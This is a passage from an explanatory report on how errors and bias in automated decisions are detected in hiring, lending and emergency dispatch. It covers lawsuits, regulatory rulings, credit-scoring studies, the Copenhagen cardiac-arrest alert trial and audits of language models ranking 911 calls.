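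Workday has lost most of the legal arguments since then. In January 2026, it argued that federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two appeals courts elsewhere had held. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected the argument, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June, she ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants in other states because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday could be liable under that law for its own conduct, even if its customers are not.

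The June ruling also allowed a claim to proceed that the software can screen out people with disabilities by using proxies, such as gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies all the allegations and says its software considers only job qualifications. As in the State Farm case, none of the rulings found that the software is biased.

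The plaintiffs asked the court on September 14 to certify the case as a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, applicants would have to sue one at a time, which few could afford.

### What repeated rejection can prove

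Mobley's long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had that average chance each time and the outcomes were independent, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about one in 2,700. If he applied for more competitive jobs and had a 2% chance each time, the probability would be about 13%. With so many people applying, thousands could have records like his even if the software were fair.

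A rejection within hours is slightly better evidence, because it suggests that nobody read the application closely. But an employer can also reject people quickly with a fixed rule that involves no AI, such as a required licence.

Workday's November filings point to larger gaps in the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday handed over contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the case. The case now covers three features built by two companies, and each employer can switch them on or off.

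Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is a weak natural experiment. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software was biased.

Employers' records could provide a much better test. Suppose an employer advanced 20% of applicants under 40 and 18% of those over 40 before it switched on Candidate Skills Match, and afterward still advanced 20% of the younger group but only 12% of the older group. If similar employers that never used the feature saw no such change, the software probably caused the drop. A researcher could estimate missing ages from graduation years.

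Lawsuits like this are rare, and experts cited by Claims Journal suggest that this is partly because suing over new technology is difficult. Private suits matter more in the United States now that federal agencies have withdrawn from this area. In April 2025, President Trump ordered two agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

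### Why audits and lawsuits can both be accurate

The recent audits found little or no bias against Black applicants or women, while the Workday plaintiffs allege bias on a vast scale. Both can be true because they concern different things.

The audits tested general-purpose language models with short prompts. Workday's features are separate products that employers configure themselves, and nobody has published an audit of them in use. Results for GPT-5.6 Terra therefore don't show how Candidate Skills Match performs.

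The two also cover different stages of hiring. An audit stops at the model's answer, while an applicant sees the final outcome, which also depends on the employer's threshold, how many applications the recruiter reads, and whether the recruiter follows a biased recommendation. These later steps can lead to an unfair rejection even when the score was fair, and a recruiter can correct an unfair score.

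The most important difference is that a paired audit compares résumés that are identical except for the name, so it detects only bias triggered by the name, whereas a disparate-impact claim compares real groups of people, whose résumés differ. Suppose a tool ignores names but rejects everyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history, and that 40% of applicants who have had a serious illness have such a gap, compared with 10% of other applicants. A name-swapping audit would find no bias, even though the tool would reject applicants who have had a serious illness at four times the rate of the others. The disability claim against Workday alleges something close to this.

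The audits also provide little evidence on the age claim, which is the largest part of the case so far. Names reveal little about age, and Gao and colleagues deliberately gave both candidates in each pair the same age. Bone and colleagues, who also varied graduation dates, found a bias against older applicants. To test the plaintiffs' claims directly, an auditor would have to vary graduation dates and employment gaps inside Workday's own product.

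### The Eightfold case

A newer lawsuit concerns data collection rather than bias. On January 20, 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers, including Microsoft and Chevron. They allege that it compiles data from social media and other online sources into reports that applicants never see, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people as, for example, a "team player" or an "introvert" before anyone reads their applications.

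The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that lets people see and dispute their credit reports. It also covers background reports that companies sell to employers. If the law applies to Eightfold, applicants could see the information the software produces about them and correct mistakes.

That would also help with correlated errors that don't single out a race or age group, such as a report that confuses an applicant with someone of the same name. The applicant would need to prove only that the report was wrong, not that the error affected a whole group.

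Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it makes software that employers use internally to analyze information from applicants. The case may therefore depend largely on where the data came from. A tool that only reads the résumé an applicant submitted is much less like a credit bureau than a tool that adds information from other sources.

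### Automated dismissal

Software also decides who keeps a job. Dismissed workers can challenge these decisions more easily than rejected applicants can, because they know they have lost a job and can often identify the event that led to it. They also have more to lose, since a dismissal can end their income the same day.

In 2019, The Verge published documents in which a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each warehouse worker's speed and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in just over a year. The company said supervisors could override the system. The documents do not show how many of the dismissals were mistakes, but an accurate count of items per hour can still mislead, for instance if a worker's scanner was broken.

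Ride-hailing and delivery platforms usually dismiss workers by blocking their accounts, which is called deactivation. Uber deactivated several drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud, and the drivers sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its international headquarters. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

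The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and that Uber had to give the drivers a meaningful explanation. Six months later, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully. The appeal court did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud, so its ruling is strong evidence of how Uber made the decisions but not of how often they were wrong.

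Some deactivations depend on facial recognition. Uber Eats blocked Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, in 2021 after its identity check failed to match his selfies with his profile picture. He sued for race discrimination, and the company settled in 2024. The settlement doesn't prove anything about the software's accuracy, but the case shows how a facial recognition error can end someone's work without a customer complaint.

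For its 2025 report *The Gig Trap*, Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty said a company had deactivated them at some point, and almost half of those said it later cleared them of wrongdoing. The sample was small and did not represent platform workers in general, and the answers don't distinguish decisions by software from decisions by staff. They also leave out people who were wrongly blocked and gave up, a gap that also makes insurance appeals hard to interpret.

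Platforms have a reason to act quickly when a passenger reports an assault, because waiting a week for a full review could put others in danger. That justifies an immediate suspension while someone investigates, but not a permanent dismissal without an investigation. It is also a poor argument for automating dismissals over slow deliveries, where a few days' delay would hurt nobody.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which gave member states until December 2, 2026, to adopt it into national law, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The Uber ruling suggests that courts will have to examine whether a human really made the decision. Uber employees had looked at the drivers' cases, but the parties disputed whether those employees had decided anything.

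## Lending: loan records, regulators' findings and court rulings

Lenders learn more about their mistakes than employers do, because they record a loss when a borrower stops paying. But that evidence covers only people who got a loan.

### How a credit model learns from past loans

To build a credit model, a lender collects records of old loans, including what it knew about each borrower when it made the loan, such as income, debts and late payments. It labels each loan by its outcome, for example as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind within three years. A computer then finds the combination of factors that best separates the defaults from the other loans. The model uses these factors to estimate a new applicant's probability of default, and the lender approves the loan if the estimate is low enough.

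A refused application has no repayment outcome, so the model can't learn from it. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the lender approves 600, of whom 30 default. The lender's records show an error rate of 5%. If 280 of the 400 people it refused would have repaid, then 310 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, or 31%.

The lender then becomes stricter and refuses another 100 people, eight of whom would have defaulted. Its recorded error rate falls to 22 in 500, or 4.4%, which looks like an improvement, but its true error rate rises to 39%. The lender may also make less money. If a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, refusing these people avoids losses equal to the profit on 72 repaid loans but gives up the profit on 92.

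Many of the 280 original refusals were still reasonable. With these costs, a lender breaks even when 10% of borrowers default, and 30% of the 400 people it refused would have defaulted. It could lend profitably to the good risks among them only if it could identify them.

Missing outcomes can also make a model underestimate risk. If loan officers approved applicants without a credit history only when those applicants had large savings, few of these borrowers would have defaulted. A model trained on their loans without data on savings could treat a lack of credit history as a sign of low risk.

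Lenders don't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. They can get some evidence by checking how those applicants handled loans from other companies. They can also approve a small random sample of people just below the threshold and see who repays. The random sample gives better evidence, but the lender has to pay for the extra defaults.

### Noisier scores for people with thin files

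*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) is the best-known attempt to measure what lenders can't see. It linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymized US consumers to property records and to marketing data that identified minority and low-income households.

They estimated the missing outcomes in two ways. First, they looked at other debts, since someone who fails to get a mortgage may still have a car loan. Second, they used the timing of government exams that check whether banks serve their whole community. Banks lend a little more freely just before an exam, so some people get mortgages that the same bank would have refused them a few months earlier. Whether those people repay shows how risky applicants near the threshold are.

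VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% to 9% less accurate at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others, as measured by the area under the curve, which reflects how well a score ranks applicants by risk. The gap came mainly from the data, since training a separate model for each group barely narrowed it, even with machine learning and hundreds of variables. About half of the gap came from differences in what applicants' credit files contained, including thin files, which hold few loans or only a few years of history.

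A noisy score can cost a good borrower a loan even if it is right on average. Let *s* be how far an applicant's score lies above the average, *V* the variance of true creditworthiness among applicants, and *N* the variance of the noise in the score. If both follow a bell curve, as Blattner and Nelson assume, the lender's best estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness is

estimate = *s* × *V*/(*V* + *N*).

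If *V* = 1 and *N* = 0.25, an applicant with a score of 1 gets an estimate of 0.8. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise for minority applicants has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large, which would raise *N* to 1.21 and cut the estimate for a minority applicant with the same score to 0.45. A lender that requires 0.6 would approve the first applicant and refuse the second. For people with low scores, noise raises the estimate, making them look closer to average.

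In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would shrink the gaps in approval rates by up to half. That figure is less certain than the difference in accuracy, partly because the model leaves out interest rates, and a real lender might respond to uncertainty by charging more instead of refusing. Imprecise scores can also perpetuate themselves, according to the study, because people who can't get credit can't build the record that would make their next score more accurate.

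*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a guide to AI risks in Indian education and lending, suggests counting a harm as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Thin files fit that test badly, because a better model trained on the same reports would help very little. The lender would need new information, such as rent payments, so a hazard analysis has to cover the data as well as the model.

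### Who gains from better models

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther studied what happens when lenders replace a traditional statistical model with machine learning. They trained both kinds of model on nearly ten million US mortgages issued from 2009 to 2013. The machine-learning model predicted default more accurately overall. It lowered the estimated risk for most white and Asian borrowers, but for only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

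The researchers found that the difference came mainly from the new model's greater flexibility in fitting how income, debt and other factors combine to predict default. The model's ability to work out borrowers' race from other facts mattered less, so removing proxies for race would not have removed most of the difference.

They also simulated how lenders would use the predictions. Slightly more people got loans, and the gaps in approval rates between groups narrowed a little, but the gaps in interest rates widened. Blattner and Nelson cite an earlier version of the study as a warning that machine learning can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups, but the published simulation doesn't support that. All the data came from approved mortgages, so the results are weaker evidence about the people lenders had been turning away.

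Other evidence that better models widen access is encouraging, but each piece has a weakness. In 2019, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator of consumer lending, published figures that the online lender Upstart had produced about its own model, which also uses applicants' education and work history. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower.

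Sabrina Howell and colleagues (2024) found that banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating the processing of the US government's pandemic loans to small businesses. The government carried the risk of default, so the finding shows the benefit of removing human discretion and paperwork more than the accuracy of any credit model.

Leaving a trait out of the data doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kelley and colleagues, in which lending models reinforced gender gaps without using applicants' gender. The study also found that machine learning models discriminated less than simpler models.

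### Apple Card and Earnest

In November 2019, a software developer complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021, the department reported that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination and that men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar results.

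Spouses can share all their money and still have very different credit records, for instance if one is only an additional user on the other's cards. The inquiry is strong evidence about how the bank treated applicants with similar records, but it did not settle whether those records measured men's and women's creditworthiness equally well. The department also criticized the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had left customers guessing at the reasons for their credit limits.

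Earnest, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair effects. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A graduate with a good salary could get a worse score because other people from the same college had failed to repay. The state also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and gave some people inaccurate reasons for refusals.

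Earnest settled, so no court ruled on these claims, and the settlement doesn't show how many people the company wrongly refused. Regulators need access to a model's inputs to find problems like the college variable, which an audit that only swapped applicants' names would have missed.

### The duty to give reasons

A US lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the main reasons, or how to get them. The reasons must be specific and describe the factors the lender actually used. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained how this applies to AI. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, for example, the lender probably could not give "insufficient projected income" as the reason. If the lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

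The CFPB withdrew that circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The duty still applies because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but lenders now have less official guidance on how to meet it.

The reasons for a refusal are easy to find with a simple score, because each factor adds or subtracts a known number of points. In a complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either a new job or a large card balance, and an applicant has both. Software that looks for reasons by changing one factor at a time will find that neither matters, since the model still refuses the applicant after each change. If the model instead refuses only people who have both, the same software will find that each factor decided the case by itself. Other methods would attribute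 the refusal equally to both factors. A lender can therefore give different "main reasons" for the same refusal, depending on the method it chooses.

Even an accurate reason may not help an applicant much, because US lenders don't have to explain why a factor matters or how much the applicant would need to change. Lenders worry that detailed reasons will help people game the score, but the Kenyan experiment suggests that lenders can disclose a well-designed rule without losing much accuracy.

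### The European rulings

European data protection law gives people more rights when a decision is fully automated, so companies have a reason to argue that somebody else made the decision. After a bank refused a woman a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

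In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. On the view of SCHUFA, the German credit agency, the woman could not have got an explanation, because the agency would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how the score worked.

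Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law provided such an authorization. It did not rule on whether the woman's score was accurate.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of such an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said only that it had given certain personal data equal weight.

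The court ruled that she had a right to know which of her data the agency had used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been €2,000 lower.

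That kind of explanation is useful and avoids dividing the blame between factors. But several changes might each have led to approval, and the company can choose which one to mention. An applicant also can't easily check whether the explanation is true.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. These rights are strong but can be slow to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and more than five years later the customer was still trying to enforce that decision.

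### Language models as loan underwriters

Researchers who test language models as loan underwriters have mostly looked at whether the models treat applicants equally.

Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked several leading models of the time whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. Telling the model to use no bias removed the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap by more than half.

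The prompts stated each applicant's race, which a lender would have no good reason to do. The models tested are also long out of date. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models with applicants' names as the only indication of race and found no clear racial gap in lending.

Neither study could show whether the models chose people who would repay. A lender could test this by running a model on old applications and comparing its predictions with whether the borrowers repaid. But the lender would again have no repayment records for the people it had refused.

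### US rules on unequal effects

The Earnest case partly concerned disparate impact, the legal theory that the Workday plaintiffs also rely on. For decades, the federal equal credit regulation recognized this theory through an "effects test." On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the test and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

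The agency had never taken that position before. The proposal had drawn about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. Fair-housing groups and two companies that test lending models for bias filed the first in May. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21, and written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB because the act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration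 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit on October 29.

Lenders still may not discriminate on purpose. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, covers disparate impact. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did. But for a car loan or credit card, a federal challenge to a variable like Earnest's college variable would now be much harder unless the lender had chosen it to discriminate. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to look for such variables in their own models.

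### People who never applied

Loan records leave out everyone who didn't apply. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 1,000 people who could repay a loan. In one, 600 apply and the lender approves 480. In the other, 200 apply and it approves 160. The approval rate is 80% in both, so a study of applications would find no difference, yet three times as many people in the first neighborhood get a loan.

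Some people who don't apply for a loan may not want one. Others may expect a refusal, or may never have seen an offer because the lender's marketing software didn't select them. Loan records don't show which reason applies. A lender could therefore have a model that treats every applicant fairly and marketing that keeps many good borrowers from applying.

The CFPB's April rule affects this group too. The old regulation banned lenders from discouraging applications, and Rouzer says it had kept some lenders from avoiding Black neighborhoods when choosing branch locations or advertising. The ban now focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate. In May, the CFPB also dropped pricing and reasons for refusals from the data small-business lenders must report, so researchers will know less even about the firms that do apply.

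To study people who never applied, researchers would have to start with a random sample of adults instead of a lender's files. They could ask who had wanted a loan and why some of them had not applied, then use credit reports to estimate how many of these non-applicants a lender would have approved.

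## Emergency dispatch: a randomized trial and case studies

An emergency call center rarely turns anyone away, but it decides how soon help arrives. In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival is usually estimated to fall by 7% to 10% for every minute without CPR or a defibrillator. An appeal would come too late, so a caller given too low a priority can only call back.

Sending an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it can also harm people, because it is then unavailable to someone who does. The harm is small when ten ambulances are free and may be serious when only one is. The best decision threshold depends on how this harm compares with that of missing an emergency, so it can change within an hour.

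### Where AI enters a call

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an emergency call into six phases. The call-taker finds out where the patient is and what has happened, asks about the scene, and sends help. The call-taker then passes on new details, tells the caller what to do until help arrives (such as CPR), and ends the call when the crew takes over.

Before a call-taker answers, software can handle a non-emergency line or check whether a caller is reporting a known incident. During the call, it can transcribe or translate what the caller says, listen for signs of cardiac arrest, or suggest a priority. Afterward, it can check whether the call-taker asked the right questions.

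Staff shortages are a major reason dispatch centers use AI. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 774 US centers in which about one in four dispatch positions was vacant between 2019 and 2022. NPR's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centers that give non-emergency calls to AI. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, a system called Ava has handled more than 220,000 such calls, according to The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026). The main danger is that someone with a real emergency calls the non-emergency line by mistake, so the software has to recognize the emergency and quickly transfer the caller to a person.

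Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on December 3 that 42% of 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The survey covered 740 emergency communications professionals, who thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. The 42% is a weak guide to how many callers AI affects, because it counts centers that are only evaluating AI the same as those that use it on every call. The respondents were also individuals, so a large center could count several times. Sponsorship is another reason for caution with such surveys. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) announced a survey that found growing openness to AI, but the association produced the survey with Carbyne, which sells AI for 911 calls.

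### The Copenhagen trial

The strongest evidence on whether AI helps dispatchers comes from a randomized trial in Copenhagen, which Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. The trial tested software from the Danish company Corti that listens to calls and alerts dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. In an earlier study of recorded calls, the software recognized 84.1% of arrests, compared with 72.5% for dispatchers, but raised more false alarms.

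From September 2018 to the end of 2019, the software analyzed 169,049 live emergency calls and flagged 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert for each flagged call. They later checked which patients had had a cardiac arrest and whether the dispatcher had recognized it.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
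| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. The trial didn't establish that the alerts helped, though a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

### Why good recognition did not help much

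The software recognized 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers without alerts recognized 77.5%. Of every 100 arrests, the software would flag about 85, but dispatchers would recognize about 77 of those unaided. Even if they acted on every alert, they would therefore recognize only about eight more.

Useful alerts were also rare. Of the 2,581 alerts that dispatchers saw, 2,263 were false alarms. Another 288 or so concerned arrests that dispatchers would probably have recognized anyway, judging by the group without alerts. That leaves about 30 alerts, or one in 85, that could have changed anything. A dispatcher who has seen dozens of unhelpful alerts has some reason to discount the next one.

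Dispatchers failed to recognize 22 cardiac arrests after the software had flagged them. They seem to have trusted the software too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. The trial's main figures don't show whether they ignored those alerts, saw them too late, or questioned the caller again and got misleading answers.

Raising the alert threshold might remove alerts for the unclear calls in which dispatchers most need help, while lowering it would add to the roughly nine false alarms already occurring each day. If a center automatically sent an extra crew to each false alarm and each trip took an hour, it would lose about nine crew-hours a day.

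The trial mainly measured recognition of cardiac arrests, not survival, and its dispatchers were already good at recognizing the arrests that the software flagged. Alerts might help less experienced dispatchers more, and newer software might help more if it catches arrests that people tend to miss. Finding out requires repeating the trial, because the software's accuracy on recorded calls does not show how much an alert adds to what the dispatcher already knows.

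Simulations are an even weaker substitute. Li and colleagues built a dispatcher from a language model and had four physicians assess 100 simulated calls. The dispatcher contacted the right additional services in 94% of cases and gave advice in 91%. But another language model played the caller, using patient records and a style based on five real transcripts. The researchers recommend the system for training and for testing protocols. The evidence supports those uses better than it supports handling live calls.

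### Seattle's undisclosed prompts

Since December 2023, the Seattle Fire Department has used Corti's software to listen to all of the city's 911 medical calls and prompt dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber, or order an ambulance.

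A wrong prompt in Seattle could lead to too little help, unlike a false alarm in Copenhagen, which could lead to too much. It could also remove the caller from the city's performance figures. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that in 2022 the fire department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from its time standards and stopped tracking how long they take.

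The department says dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. In 2024, its medical director credited the software with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line, which the department later corrected to 32%. The Next Web takes the increase as a sign that dispatchers follow most prompts, but that depends on how many prompts the software issued. Suppose transfers rose from 1,000 to 1,320 because dispatchers followed 320 prompts. They would have followed 80% of the prompts if the software issued 400, but only 10% if it issued 3,200.

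An increase in transfers could mean that more people with minor problems got suitable care, or that more people with serious problems waited too long. In May, the department had no figures on patient outcomes to share. The medical director had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but he said in 2025 that they hadn't. Even so, he said the system had been validated and that "the next step is to turn it on for higher-acuity calls," meaning more serious ones. In September, officials told the city council that the University of Washington was evaluating the program.

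The department did not tell callers about the software or put it through public review. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that a city technology officer warned in 2019, four years before the live prompts began, that AI could introduce bias into life-or-death decisions. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but almost none appear to have been taken. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts want the department to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

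The department could have tested for these hazards. For example, it could have checked whether the software transferred callers with strong accents more often than other callers with the same symptoms. Software that responds to how people talk also needs testing on calls from people having strokes, who may speak slowly or unclearly.

The department has been more open about a less consequential product, Corti software that transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. In August 2026, it scheduled a trial. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) says that paramedics will tell patients about the transcription, as applicable, and turn it off if they object. 911 callers cannot opt out of software that may affect whether an ambulance comes.

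### An Ohio translator that few people could text

When a caller's message is translated, the dispatcher has to set the caller's priority from the translation. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, examined a service in an Ohio city of about 900,000 people, which advertised that people could text 911 in 55 languages. Sara Court and Micha Elsner are researchers at Ohio State University, and Lara Downing works for a refugee organization. In September 2025, Court and Downing visited the call center with two colleagues, who tried texting in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali.

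The system had trouble with both Arabic and Nepali. It was designed for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but people usually text in their local dialect, with different words and spellings. For Nepali, it recognized only the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area come from the Bhutanese-Nepali community and text almost entirely in Latin letters. The colleague who tested it wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and couldn't find all the characters he needed. Messages in non-Latin scripts also worked only on AT&T's network.

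Neither the dispatcher nor the person texting could easily notice a translation mistake. The dispatcher could see the original message and the translation, but usually couldn't read the original. The person texting saw neither the translation nor the language the system had detected, and didn't know that software was translating. No human translator checked the messages, even afterward.

The supplier had given the center's staff no evaluation data. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the US cybersecurity agency, says that adopting such tools takes significant evaluation. Even a small test with local residents would have exposed the problem.

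Two people tested the translator on one day, so the visit can't show how often it fails. People who speak little English can also get help from human interpreters on voice calls, and dispatchers ask people who text whether they can safely call instead. A translator would help someone who can't speak aloud, such as a person hiding from a violent partner, if it worked in the language that person writes. It could make things worse if it led people to text when they could have called and reached an interpreter. One local news report encouraged this by presenting the service as a replacement for interpreters.

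The center used interpreters for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024 (0.6%), although 6.4% of area residents over the age of five speak English less than "very well." Some of these residents probably get a relative to call, or speak enough English to manage. Others may not call at all, and call records can't be used to count them, just as loan records can't be used to count people who never apply.

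### Duplicate crash calls in New Orleans

New Orleans has limited its software to a much narrower task. A serious crash can prompt dozens of calls, which may delay someone reporting a different emergency. The city uses a Carbyne tool to screen out duplicates, but only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 meters of a reported crash. If the caller is reporting the same crash, the software can give an update. Otherwise, it passes the call to a person.

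The city had used the tool for about two years when a newspaper headline in July 2026 said AI would answer 911 calls "instead of a human." TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) explains the tool's limits. The tool works only when nobody is free to answer, so it should be compared with waiting in a queue, which makes the case for it fairly strong.

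Some hazards remain. A second crash could happen within 200 meters of the first, or a caller might know that the car is now on fire. Someone reporting a burglary in a nearby apartment would also reach the software first. The city could measure these risks by reviewing the calls that the software treated as duplicates and counting those that reported a new emergency or important new information. This is much easier than evaluating Seattle's prompts, because a reviewer can usually tell from the recording whether a call was a duplicate.

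### Police priorities in eleven language models

Software that ranks police calls can also harm the person the caller describes. If it ranks a call too high, armed officers may rush to someone who has done nothing wrong.

Guey and colleagues tested 11 language models on 15 pairs of invented 911 calls. In ten pairs, the calls were identical except for one added detail. Five of these gave someone a Muslim name or Islamic dress, and five described the suspect as a Black man. In the other five pairs, a person was a man in one call and a woman in the other. Each model assigned a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialized response). It rated every call 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 answers across all models.

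The measure of bias was the difference in average priority between the two versions. For example, if a man with a backpack near a monument gets priority 2 in every run, and adding a Muslim name raises this to 3 in nine of 30 runs, the difference is 0.3.

The differences appeared mainly when the seriousness of the call was unclear, and largely disappeared when the facts determined the priority. They were largest for religious appearance, followed by gender and race. Gender had a much larger effect in Mandarin, while race had a larger effect in English, so a center can't assume that a model it tested in one language will behave the same way in another. In several scenarios, the added detail changed the priority in the opposite direction to a simple stereotype.

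The number of answers makes the study look more precise than it is. The researchers set the models to vary as little as possible between runs and changed only the opening and closing phrases, using ten pairs. The 30 runs were therefore mostly near-repeats, like the variants in the ChatGPT Health test, and the evidence for each type of bias comes from five scenarios.

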